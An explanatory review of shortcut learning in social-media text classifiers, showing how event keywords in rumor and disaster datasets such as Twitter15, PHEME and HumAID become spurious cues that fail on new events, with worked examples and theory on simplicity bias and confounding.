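# Shortcut Learning in Text Classifiers: Event Keywords as Spurious Cues and Failure on New Events

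## Text classifiers, events and shortcuts

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list, such as "rumor" or "not a rumor". Journalists and relief agencies want such programs because social-media posts arrive too fast to sort by hand. *Mining Social Media for Newsgathering* (Zubiaga, 2018) puts the rate at hundreds or even thousands of posts a minute.

Most classifiers learn from posts that people have labeled, and those posts usually come from a limited number of news stories. A classifier can learn to connect the names, places and hashtags in those stories with particular labels. It then does well on other posts about the same stories but badly on posts about new ones. This is shortcut learning, a fault that researchers have also found in image recognition and medical diagnosis.

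### Learning from labeled posts

For each post, a classifier calculates a probability for every label on its list, using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps so as to lower the average error over the training posts. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here N is the number of training posts, xᵢ is the text of one post, yᵢ is its correct label, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the classifier gives that label. A post adds almost nothing to the sum when this probability is close to 1, and a lot when it is close to 0. Every post has the same weight, so a story with eighty training posts counts eighty times as much as a story with one. The formula doesn't take into account why the classifier made a prediction, so any pattern in the text that raises the probability of the correct label lowers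 the error.

Researchers now usually start with a language model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text, and train it further on labeled posts to produce a fine-tuned classifier. A newer alternative is a prompted language model, a large model that classifies text from written instructions with few or no labeled examples.

Developers test a classifier on labeled posts held back from training, usually chosen at random, and count how many it labels correctly. Random selection makes the test posts resemble the training posts, since both are drawn from the same pool. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The score is a fair estimate of performance on other posts from that pool, but it may not predict performance on next year's posts if they differ from the pool, as posts about news often do.

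An event-mixed split divides posts at random, so posts about the same story appear in both the training and test sets. An event-separated split keeps all posts about a story in the same set, so the test set contains only unfamiliar stories. When Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, switched from event-mixed to event-separated splits, the accuracy of leading rumor detectors on two standard datasets fell by more than 40 percentage points.

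### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation here means a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in the situations where people will use the model. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model relies on for its predictions. A classifier may ignore many of the spurious correlations in its training data, so counting them does not show which ones it relies on.

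*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts, defining them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. In one of its examples, a program for detecting pneumonia in X-ray scans worked well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly poorly on scans from other hospitals. The program had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scan. Because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others, it could guess reasonably well from the hospital while learning little about pneumonia itself. A classifier trained on a collection of posts can use the event in the same way that this program used the hospital.

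Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by how far they generalize. Many rules fit the training data, fewer also work on an i.i.d. test set, and fewer still work on data that differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut passes the i.i.d. test but fails on the systematically different data, while the rule the designers intended works on both. Therefore, no i.i.d. test, however large, can distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

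They add that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging, and this applies to event words too. Someone sorting more posts about last week's flood may reasonably use that flood's hashtag, but the hashtag is a spurious cue for someone preparing for the next flood. The intended rule is clearer when the task is to judge truth. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, a survey of 75 datasets, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) point out that outside a dataset nobody can determine whether a claim is true from its event or topic alone.

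### How researchers build event datasets

An event is a real-world happening or news story that a group of posts is about, such as one flood or one celebrity's death. An event keyword is a word, name, place or hashtag that marks a post as being about one event. An event type, such as floods, includes many events. The word "flood" recurs from one flood to the next, whereas #JakartaFlood, an example from *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events* (Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues, 2025), is specific to one.

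Wu and Hooi describe the usual way of building a dataset from events. Researchers first choose newsworthy events from fact-checking websites such as Snopes or on the advice of professionals such as journalists. They then extract keywords from each event's central claim and search a social media platform for posts that contain them. They keep the influential posts, those with many reposts or replies, and label them.

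Because the keyword search returns only posts that contain the keywords, nearly every post about an event shares the same few words. These words are mostly neutral names of people, places and things, as Wu and Hooi note, and express little or no opinion on whether the claim is true. Selecting posts by popularity can make them even more alike, because widely shared posts about one story often repeat the same headline.

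Posts can be labeled at the event level, where every post about an event receives the same label, or at the post level, where people judge each post on its own. Event-level labeling takes little work, since a single fact-check covers dozens of posts, but it can produce clear errors. Wu and Hooi found a post labeled "false" that linked to an authentic Reuters photograph of the Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 disaster. It received that label because Snopes had debunked a different, fabricated picture.

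Actual datasets do not always fit these two forms neatly. In *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning*, Ma, Gao and Wong (2017) gave each post the label that fact-checking sites had assigned to its event, but reversed the label if the post denied the story. For example, they labeled a post true if it denied a false story. Wu and Hooi class the result as event-level labeling, which fairly describes most of the posts but not all.

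### How the procedure ties words to labels

In one invented event, a false story spreads that the Corrow Dam has burst. In another, a true story spreads that a singer named Ada Quill has died. A researcher collects fifty posts about each by searching for "Corrow" and "Quill", and labels them at the event level, so all fifty dam posts are "false" and all fifty Quill posts are "true".

Suppose that thirty of the dam posts and fifteen of the Quill posts cite no source. A classifier that labeled posts false when they cite no source and true otherwise would be right on thirty dam posts and thirty-five Quill posts, or 65 out of 100. If it instead labeled every post containing "Corrow" false and every post containing "Quill" true, it would be right on all 100. An event-mixed split would not expose this second rule, because both names would also appear in the test posts and the rule would score perfectly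 there too.

A month later, the town of Corrow opens a new bridge, and the name rule marks every true report of the opening as false. Posts about a bank failure in another country contain neither name, so its output is a guess. The rule about sources was much weaker in training, but it would still be right about 65 percent of the time if people's habits of citing sources stayed the same.

Labeling each post separately weakens the correlation between words and labels but does not remove it. Suppose the researcher now labels each post "rumor" or "not a rumor" and finds 40 rumors among the Corrow posts and 15 among the Quill posts. Calling every Corrow post a rumor and every Quill post not a rumor would still be right for 75 of the 100 posts, compared with 55 for calling every post a rumor.

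Real datasets with post-level labels show the same unevenness. In a five-event release of PHEME, a collection of posts about breaking news, the share of rumors runs from 22.0 percent for the Charlie Hebdo shooting to 52.8 percent for the Ottawa shooting (Zubiaga, Wong Sak Hoi and colleagues, 2016, *PHEME dataset of rumours and non-rumours*). In HumAID, a collection of posts about disasters, 493 of the 2,217 posts about the 2016 Kaikoura earthquake in New Zealand are labeled "caution and advice", compared with only 35 of the 2,036 about the 2017 earthquake in Mexico (Alam, Qazi and colleagues, 2021, *HumAID*). If each word stands for its event, the word "Kaikoura" makes the advice label about thirteen times as likely as the word "Mexico" does, even though "Kaikoura" contains no advice.

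### The tasks and the main datasets

Work on event keywords has concentrated on a few tasks. Rumor detection separates rumors from other posts, or sorts rumors by whether they proved true. A rumor in this literature may turn out to be true. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a circulating story that seems credible but is hard to verify. Fake-news detection asks whether an article or post is false. Disaster classification sorts messages by their use to relief workers, for instance into reports of damage, requests for help and expressions of sympathy. Abuse detection looks for insults, threats and hate speech, and events matter there because posts about one controversy share its names and slogans.

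Six datasets recur in this research, all of them collections from Twitter, now X:

- Twitter15 has 1,490 posts about 298 events in four nearly equal classes: true rumor, false rumor, unverified rumor and non-rumor. Ma and colleagues built it from an older collection, with the event-based labels described above.
- Twitter16 has 818 posts about 182 events, with the same classes and the same labeling.
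- PHEME covers nine events from 2014 and 2015, and journalists labeled each of its posts separately.
- HumAID has about 77,000 posts from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019, with post-level labels in ten humanitarian categories and an eleventh for posts that the labelers could not judge.
- CrisisLex consists of two collections: about 28,000 posts from 26 disasters, with detailed categories, and about 60,000 from six disasters, labeled only as related or unrelated.
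- TREC-IS, the Incident Streams track of the Text Retrieval Conference, is a research competition with two tasks. As *UCD-CS at TREC 2021 Incident Streams Track* (2021) explains, entrants assign each post one or more types of information and estimate its priority.

PHEME and HumAID were collected with care, but both still relied on keywords. For PHEME, when journalists reported a breaking event, Zubiaga and colleagues tracked its main hashtags and keywords on Twitter's live feed. They kept posts above a threshold of retweets, which ranged from 2 for small stories to 100 for large ones. The journalists labeled the posts later, once the facts were known. Five of the events were breaking news that produced many rumors. The other four were single stories known in advance, and their labels are lopsided. For example, 237 of the 241 posts about a secret Prince concert in Toronto are rumors.

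For HumAID, Alam and colleagues gathered more than 24 million posts using event-specific keywords and hashtags. They removed posts that were from outside the dates and areas of the disasters, not in English, very short, or labeled irrelevant by an earlier classifier. They also removed near-duplicates, because if a random split puts copies of a post in both the training and test sets, a classifier can label the test copy correctly from memory. For Hurricane Dorian, this left 18,580 of about 1.8 million posts, and paid workers labeled a sample of the remaining posts. The filters were not designed to remove event keywords from the posts.

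Researchers still use the disaster collections. Seeberger and colleagues tested on HumAID, CrisisLex and TREC-IS in 2025, and *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026) uses ten HumAID events as its benchmark.

### Scores and what to compare them with

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of posts that a classifier labels correctly. It can mislead when one class is much larger than the others. The five-event release of PHEME contains 3,830 non-rumors and 1,972 rumors, so a program that labels every post a non-rumor is 66 percent accurate even though it detects no rumors.

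Macro F1 guards against this. For each class, precision is the share of the posts given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of the posts deserving it that receive it. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Seeberger and colleagues prefer it for disaster messages because the most critical categories tend to be the rarest. On PHEME, a program that always answers "not a rumor" has an F1 of 0.80 for non-rumors and 0 for rumors, so its macro F1 is 0.40.

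A score is hard to interpret without a baseline, the score of a method that uses no relevant information. One baseline is chance, which means guessing labels at random in proportion to their frequency in the data. The expected F1 for each class is then roughly that class's share of the data, so macro F1 is roughly 1 divided by the number of classes, which is 0.50 for two classes, 0.25 for four and 0.10 for ten. Another baseline is to always guess the most common class. On Twitter15 and Twitter16, whose four classes are nearly equal in size, this gives an accuracy of 25 percent, the same as chance, and a macro F1 of 0.10. For HumAID, where chance macro F1 is about 0.10, *HUMAID-NER* (2026) reports a typical macro F1 of 0.70 to 0.75 for classifiers built on transformers, the family of neural networks that includes BERT.

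The baseline depends on which version of a dataset is used. *Towards Propagation Uncertainty* (2021) lists 638 false, 1,067 true and 697 unverified rumors in PHEME, so always answering "true" for these rumors is right 44 percent of the time. Wu and Hooi used a balanced sample of 973 PHEME posts in four classes, where always giving the same answer is right 25 percent of the time. An accuracy of 60 percent would be a good result on their sample but below the baseline on the five-event release.

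Event datasets need one more baseline, a classifier whose only input is the event a post is about. On the five-event release of PHEME, this baseline would label every post about the Ottawa shooting and the Germanwings plane crash "rumor", because rumors are the majority for those events, and every post about the other three events "not a rumor". Its accuracy would be 67 percent, barely above the 66 percent for always predicting the most common label, but its macro F1 would be 0.60, compared with 0.40 for always predicting the most common label and 0.50 for chance. On an event-mixed split of these posts, a classifier can therefore reach a macro F1 of about 0.60 from event keywords alone, without learning anything about what makes a post a rumor.

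## Why training favors event words: the theory

On the five-event release of PHEME, a classifier can reach a macro F1 of about 0.60 using only the event each post is about. But training might not produce such a classifier when the posts also contain better evidence. A small calculation shows when it would, and mathematical work on simplified models extends the answer to neural networks.

### Two events and one genuine cue

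Suppose events A and B have the same number of posts, and every post contains the name of its event. Rumors make up 90 percent of the posts about A and 10 percent of the posts about B. Each post also carries one genuine cue, such as whether it cites a source. The cue points to the correct label 75 percent of the time, for rumors and non-rumors alike and in both events.

Half of all the posts are rumors, so the odds start out even. A's name is nine times as common among rumors as among non-rumors, so it multiplies the odds of a rumor by 9. A missing source multiplies them by 3, since 75 divided by 25 is 3. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, works with the logarithms of these factors, which add up:

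log-odds of a rumor = ± ln 9 ± ln 3 ≈ ± 2.2 ± 1.1

The event term is positive for A and negative for B, and the cue term is positive when the post cites no source. With the weights that minimize cross-entropy on the training posts, the two terms add up to 3.3 in size when the event name and the cue suggest the same label, and the classifier is 96 percent sure of that label. When they disagree, the total is only 1.1 in size, but the classifier still predicts the label that the event name suggests, with 75 percent confidence.

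| Posts | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The two training events | 90% | 0.28 |
| A new event, with neither name | 75% | 0.56 |
| The names return with their association reversed | 10% | 1.70 |

No rule based on these two cues can exceed 90 percent accuracy on the training events, so the classifier is optimal by the standard of an i.i.d. test. When the names reappear with their association reversed, its cross-entropy is far worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every post a probability of one half.

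In the middle row, the classifier has learned the genuine cue at full strength, and on a new event it does exactly as well as a classifier trained on that cue alone. Its accuracy falls from 90 to 75 percent because new events lack the familiar names that helped on the old ones. Learning those names hurts accuracy only when one of them appears in a different kind of story, as with the town of Corrow and its new bridge.

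A correlation between event and label does not always change decisions. If the two events had 60 and 40 percent rumors, the name would have a weight of only 0.4, and the genuine cue would decide every case where the two disagree. Genuine cues can also combine, so two independent cues that are each right 75 percent of the time exactly tie with an event word that is right 90 percent of the time, and three outweigh it.

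Rumor rates can differ enough between real events to change the predicted label. In the five-event release of PHEME, about 34 percent of all posts are rumors, so a post with a cue three times as common in rumors as in non-rumors would have a 61 percent chance of being a rumor. Among posts about the Charlie Hebdo shooting, 22 percent are rumors, so a post with the same cue would have a 46 percent chance, and the predicted label changes to "not a rumor".

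Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) produced the reversed case with real text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, while testing invariant risk minimization, a training method that penalizes cues whose reliability varies between sources of data. They took Amazon book reviews labeled helpful or unhelpful, changed a fifth of the labels at random, and inserted a token tied to the label before common words such as "the". The token agreed with the label 70 percent of the time in one half of the training data and 90 percent in the other. An ordinary linear classifier on top of a fixed language model correctly labeled 81.4 percent of held-out reviews of the same kind, but only 11.7 percent when the token always pointed to the wrong label.

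They also found that classifiers rely more on a shortcut when the other cues are weak. They trained classifiers to distinguish two professions using biographies in which each profession was mostly paired with one gender, then reversed the pairing in the test data. Average test accuracy was 28.3 percent for five pairs of similar professions, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58.4 percent for five dissimilar pairs, such as DJ and nurse.

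### When all posts about an event share a label

Under event-level labeling, the event word always predicts the correct label, so no finite weight on it minimizes the cross-entropy. Training can push the cross-entropy toward zero by raising that weight alone, without learning the genuine cue. As the weight grows, training also does less to teach the genuine cue, because each post changes the weights in proportion to the gap between 1 and the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. This gap starts at 0.5 and is below 0.01 when the event word has a weight of 5, even if the classifier has learned nothing else.

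Still, a classifier may learn the genuine cue even when it does not need to. In the two-cue example with event-level labels, the best weight for the genuine cue falls as the weight of the event word rises, but only from 1.1 to about 0.55. It stays above zero because the genuine cue still removes some of the small remaining error. On a new event, this classifier would follow the genuine cue and be right 75 percent of the time, as before.

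Event-level labels alone therefore do not explain why a classifier would do no better than chance on new events. Something else must keep it from learning the genuine cue, and one possibility is that this cue is harder to compute.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks, under the usual training methods, to rely on the simplest cue that works. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. A cue is simple if a single threshold separates the classes, and more complex if the classes alternate in bands along a line, because the boundary then needs a piece for every switch.

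Shah and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer, trained on artificial data with d inputs. One input separates the classes with a threshold, another separates them in three bands, and the rest are noise. Either of the first two inputs alone predicts the label perfectly. They proved that gradient descent from small random weights produces a network with very low test error that relies almost entirely on the threshold input. Its weights on that input are roughly √d times as large as those on the banded input.

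The effect was just as extreme in their experiments. A network given one simple cue and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly, used only the simple one. When they removed the simple cue, networks learned the complex cues and reached 100 percent accuracy. They also trained image networks on pictures of a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph of a car or truck. Shuffling the photographs among the pictures did not affect the predictions, even though a network trained on the photographs alone was 95.4 percent accurate.

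In another test, the networks used the simple cue even though it was right only 95 percent of the time and each of the complex cues was always right. The networks scored about 95 percent.

This fits event-level labeling well if event names are simpler than genuine cues, which is plausible. A classifier needs only one weight per name, and the name means the same thing wherever it appears in the post. A classifier must combine several words to recognize that a writer doubts a story or has evidence for it. But Shah and colleagues offered the simplicity of spurious cues as a hypothesis, and their measure of simplicity applies to numbers on a line and has no obvious equivalent for words. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition of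 a feature.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proposed a measure of a spurious cue's simplicity that also works for complicated inputs. A cue is simple when most of its variation lies along a few directions, which they judge by the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix. When they spread the variation of the backgrounds more evenly in photographs of boats and trucks, models relied on the backgrounds less. By this measure, names would be a very simple cue in a dataset with two events and a less simple one in Twitter15, whose 298 events each have their own names. That would be a reason to collect many small events instead of a few large ones, but the calculation does not involve text.

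### Large models and memorized exceptions

An overparameterized model has enough parameters to fit every training example, including those that break the general pattern. In the two-event example with post-level labels, 100 of 1,000 posts would contradict the event word and 250 would contradict the genuine cue. A model that fits all 1,000 must memorize the exceptions to whichever rule it uses. If training favors solutions with less to memorize, it favors the event word, which has fewer exceptions here and none under event-level labeling.

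Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) developed this argument from image data in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They divided examples into groups by label and spurious attribute, and measured error in the group where the model did worst. In photographs of celebrities, where blond hair correlated with being female, the smallest network misclassified 25.6 percent of the worst group. Networks large enough to fit all the training photographs misclassified more than 60 percent of it, although average error fell as networks grew.

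These networks were trained with extra weight on rare groups. Without it, models of every size did badly on their worst group. The result therefore mainly concerns why this common remedy stops working in large models, and it does not show that small models are safe under ordinary training.

The theorem of Sagawa and colleagues concerns a linear classifier with one genuine cue, one spurious cue and a large number of pure noise inputs, which it can use to memorize individual examples. The assumptions are strong:

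- The spurious cue matches the label in at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples.
- The spurious cue has almost no noise, while the genuine cue is noisy.
- At least 100 training examples break the pattern.

With enough noise inputs, the classifier then misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. Without the noise inputs, and with extra weight on rare groups, the worst-group error can be below one quarter. PHEME and HumAID are much less lopsided than 2,000 to 1, but simulations with 90 percent of examples following the pattern, the same proportion as in the two-event example, gave similar results. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5 percent, while the error of very large models leveled off at about 55 percent. When half of the examples broke the pattern, large models did better than small ones.

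Sagawa and colleagues assume that the genuine cue is noisy, and Shah and colleagues assume that it is complex. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identified two reasons why linear classifiers can rely on a shortcut even when the genuine cue is simple and perfectly predictive.

One kind of skew is called geometric. Gradient descent tends toward solutions with small weights, and separating more examples by the genuine cue takes larger weights, perhaps because a larger sample contains more hard cases. A classifier can keep its weights small by using the shortcut to separate most examples and the genuine cue only for the few exceptions.

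The other skew is statistical and comes from stopping training after a finite time. In the first steps every example has about the same error, so a shortcut that is right 90 percent of the time is pushed in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Later steps can undo this, but they get smaller as the error falls, and the shortcut's relative influence shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues copied the examples that followed the shortcut until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The networks relied more on the shortcut, even though the copies contained no new information. Reposts of one headline could have the same effect in event data, which is another reason to remove near-duplicates from the training set.

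Tuning a model for accuracy on i.i.d. data can increase its reliance on spurious features. Bombari and Mondelli analyzed linear regression in which the label depends only on the genuine features, plus noise. Without a penalty on large weights (regularization), the model on average learns nothing from the spurious features. With the penalty, it learns something from them, and the penalty strength that minimizes error on i.i.d. test data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases the model's reliance on them. They also proved that a certain kind of overparameterized model behaves as if it had such a penalty even when none is added. The proofs assume squared error and well-behaved, roughly bell-shaped data. If the result carries over to text, a developer who chooses settings on an event-mixed split will tend to choose ones that make the model rely on event words.

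### How events link words to labels

Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three ways a link between names and labels can arise, following the causal analysis in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021).

- A label-generated feature is a cue that the label itself produces. If people began to add #CorrowHoax to their posts after a fact-check, the falsehood of the story would have produced the hashtag.
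- Confounding means that a common cause influences both the cue and the label.
- Selection bias arises when the inclusion of an example depends on both the cue and the label. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset limited to movies with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror movies attract that many, genre will predict quality in the dataset.

Confounding is the explanation that best fits event data. The event determines both which names appear in the posts and how many of the posts are rumors or requests for help. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), one condition for a spurious correlation is that some factor be informative about both the features and the label in the training data. Here that factor is the event. Event-level labeling is the extreme case, in which the event fully determines the label.

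Selection adds to the problem. If a fact-checking site mostly covers false stories about a politician, a dataset built from the site will link that politician's name to falsehood, even if most stories about the politician are true. The keyword search doesn't create such links, because it doesn't select posts by label, but it ensures that nearly every post contains a word that could become linked to a label.

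The harm from shortcuts varies by task, and the mechanism alone does not predict how large it will be. When Grunenwald and colleagues created shortcuts by confounding and then reversed them, the accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell from 86.9 to 50.1 percent on the helpfulness of book reviews, from 86.2 to 24.4 percent on news topics, and from 74.0 to 62.2 percent on film genres.

Seeberger and colleagues represent disaster data as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. One path runs from the event to the post and from the post to the label. For example, a flood leads people to write about blocked roads, and a reader labels those posts as damage reports. Another arrow runs directly from the event to the label. The researchers aim to block this direct arrow and keep the path through the post.

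The direct arrow from event to label is easiest to understand under event-level labeling, where the fact-check decides the label and nobody needs to read the post. With post-level labels, people read the post, but the event can still create a spurious link between its keywords and the label without a direct arrow. This happens because the event influences both the event words and the rest of the content, which the reader uses to choose the label. For example, "Kaikoura" and the advice label occur together because the same earthquake led people to write both the name and the advice. The direct arrow is best read as a summary of all the ways in which knowing the event helps to predict the label without reading the content.

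### When an event word is real evidence

Event words do carry information. If 90 percent of the posts about an event are rumors, the event's name is a good reason to suspect the next post about it, and a classifier that ignored the name would discard useful evidence.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, answers by separating two properties of a word. A word is informative if the label's probabilities change when the word is present. A label is counterfactually invariant to a word if replacing the word, and leaving everything else alone, never changes the correct label. Eisenstein's example is a set of restaurant reviews generated with these probabilities:

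- pizza and positive, or sushi and negative: (1 + α)/4 each
- pizza and negative, or sushi and positive: (1 − α)/4 each

With α = 0.8, 90 percent of the pizza reviews and 10 percent of the sushi reviews are positive, the same proportions as in the two-event example. The word "pizza" is therefore highly informative about the label, but changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the review positive. The link between "pizza" and positive reviews depends on α, which describes one group of reviewers and could have the opposite sign in another, whereas the meaning of "delicious" is far more stable.

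So the objection is right that event words are informative, but they can still be spurious. Responding to an argument that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful ones requires knowledge of the task. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave that judgment to the analyst, who knows the application.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) propose a more detailed test in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a text's correct label would change if another suitable word replaced the word being tested. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into a text with a different label would change that text's correct label to match the first. They define a word's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. The title "Titanic"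 in a movie review scores low on both probabilities. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a good classifier must use it together with other words. They concede that the definition is strict, since context can change the effect of almost any word.

In disaster messages, event names are usually like "Titanic". "The bridge in Kaikoura has collapsed" reports damage whichever town it names. But when the task is to judge whether a message is true, the name can matter. "The Corrow dam has burst" is false in the invented example, but naming another dam could make it true. The name is then necessary, as "not" is, because it is part of the claim. It is still not sufficient, because adding "Corrow" to a true report does not make the report false.

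For truth labels, a classifier should therefore use the name to identify the claim and check it against other evidence, which the post may not contain. It should not treat the name as a sign of falsehood. Testing is also harder because swapping the name in a post may change the correct label.

A classifier should not ignore everything that an event influences. An earthquake, for example, increases the number of posts with the word "collapsed", which helps identify damage reports. Veitch and colleagues proved that a classifier whose predictions never respond to a factor such as the event can lose information that would be useful in every setting. They also show that such a classifier has the best worst-case performance when the association between the factor and the label is purely spurious and some further conditions hold. One condition is overlap, which means that every event that occurs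 with one label must also occur with another. Event-level labeling violates this condition because it gives each event only one label, so the training data contain no contrast within an event that could separate the effect of its name from that of its content.

### From simplified models to real classifiers

The theorems concern linear models or networks with one hidden layer, mostly with artificial data and cues labeled genuine or spurious in advance. A fine-tuned classifier has many layers and has learned much about language before it is trained on any labeled posts. Cues that are complex for an untrained network, such as negation, may be easy for a pretrained classifier. It may also have learned associations with names during its earlier training.

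In another experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues, the name Morgan Freeman appeared with positive movie reviews and Adam Sandler with negative ones. An ordinary classifier was right on 75.9 percent of unaltered reviews, 87.0 percent of reviews where the actor's name matched the label, and 57.4 percent where it didn't. This shows that a classifier can use real names as shortcuts, but not how much of the effect came from training on these reviews and how much from the language model's existing associations with the actors.

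The effect of model size is also unsettled. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) reports average accuracy on five tests of generalization, including several where shortcuts from the training data fail. With ordinary training, accuracy rose from 58.5 percent for the medium version of the language model GPT-2 to 64.3 percent for the large version. For T5, another language model, it rose from 69.9 percent for the large version to 70.8 percent for the three-billion-parameter version. These scores do not contradict the result of Sagawa and colleagues, who compared sizes under a different training method, but they do mean that result gives no reason to expect larger language models to rely more on event words.

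Several explanations could also be true at once. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that models fail through more than one mechanism even on the simplest tasks, and that more complicated models probably add others. Two classifiers whose performance drops equally on new events might need different remedies, because one never learned the genuine cue and the other learned it but gives event words more weight.

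Theory also cannot determine how strong the genuine cues are. The two-event classifier scores 75 percent on a new event only because the example assumes a genuine cue that is right 75 percent of the time. If the wording of real posts is only weakly related to whether a story is true, even a classifier that ignores event words will do poorly on new events.

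## Counting the links between event words and labels in datasets

Whether training favors an event word depends on how strongly the word is associated with one label, compared with the other cues in the posts. Researchers can measure this association by counting how often each word occurs with each label, without training a rumor or abuse detector. In several widely used datasets, these associations are very strong, although the numbers are easy to misread.

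### One actor's death in Twitter15

The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. Wu and Hooi counted 80 posts about it, all labeled "true", and 78 of them contain the words "paul walker". If the name appears nowhere else in the dataset, a rule that labels every post containing it "true" is always correct about those posts and finds 21 percent of the 372 true posts in Twitter15.

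Wu and Hooi set aside 10 percent of the posts for validation and split the rest three to one between training and testing. A random split puts about 53 of the 78 posts in the training set and about 18 in the test set. The classifier is therefore trained on dozens of examples of the name with one label, then tested on posts that contain the same name.

The average event in Twitter15 has five posts, but events with more than five posts that share keywords make up over 70 percent of the data in both Twitter15 and Twitter16. The five largest of PHEME's nine events make up 96 percent of the sample that Wu and Hooi used.

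Some posts in Twitter15 and Twitter16 are word-for-word copies of each other. A classifier can memorize these copies and use them to label test posts. The copies also make every word of a repeated headline correlate with the label, so deleting the actor's name would leave other words that identify the story just as well.

Labeling errors can make these links look stronger than they are. The post with the authentic MH17 photograph was mislabeled as false because it shared the words "Malaysian Airlines" and "photo" with the claim that Snopes had debunked. The error turned a counterexample to the rule that those words indicate falsehood into an example that supports it.

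### Two ways to measure a link

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how common a label is among posts that contain a word with how common it is overall:

PMI = log₂ [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

A PMI of 0 means the word gives no information about the label, and each additional bit doubles the label's share of posts with the word. About 25 percent of the posts in Twitter15 are labeled true, compared with 100 percent of those that name Paul Walker, again assuming the name occurs nowhere else. The PMI is log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits, the highest possible value for a label with that share of the data.

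Post-level labels produce weaker links. If every post in the five-event release of PHEME contained the name of its event, the PMI between the name and the label "rumor" would be about +0.6 bits for the Ottawa shooting and −0.6 bits for the Charlie Hebdo shooting.

PMI takes no account of how many posts contain the word. A misspelling that occurs in one true post and nowhere else also scores 2 bits. Researchers usually deal with this by ignoring words below some minimum count, which they have to choose arbitrarily. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistical test instead:

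z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. For Paul Walker's name, z = (1 − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / 78), which is about 15.3. For the misspelling, z is 1.7.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Because they tested 28,000 words, they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. Many more words exceeded it than a ranking by PMI would suggest. The very common words "for" and "to" were among the strongest results, though they lean only slightly toward one label.

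The formula is an approximation that works best for large n. At the same threshold, it would flag a word in Twitter15 after nine posts with the same label, while an exact calculation would require eleven. With either method, the name of a moderately large event with event-level labels would pass the threshold.

### The competency argument

Gardner and colleagues choose a value for p₀ by arguing that no single word should give any information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. They call a task with this property a competency problem.

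Gardner and colleagues reason that the meaning of a text comes from how its words combine. The word "amazing" appears in sarcastic and negated sentences as well as in praise, so a competent reader doesn't judge a movie review by that word alone. If a program can predict the labels from single words, its score no longer measures understanding. They accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants accurate labels for movie reviews, but they are concerned with testing and teaching comprehension.

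They also give a simple model of how data collection creates such links. Suppose a person draws examples from an unbiased pool with two equally common labels. Whenever a certain word appears with the second label, the person discards the example with probability r and draws again. Of the examples with the word, the person keeps all those with the first label and a fraction 1 − r of those with the second. The first label's share is then

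½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This share is 50 percent when r is 0, 67 percent when r is 0.5 and 100 percent when r is 1. Collecting more data in the same way does not change the share but reduces the random noise around it, so more words cross the threshold. When Gardner and colleagues repeated the SNLI test on about a quarter of the data, far fewer words crossed it.

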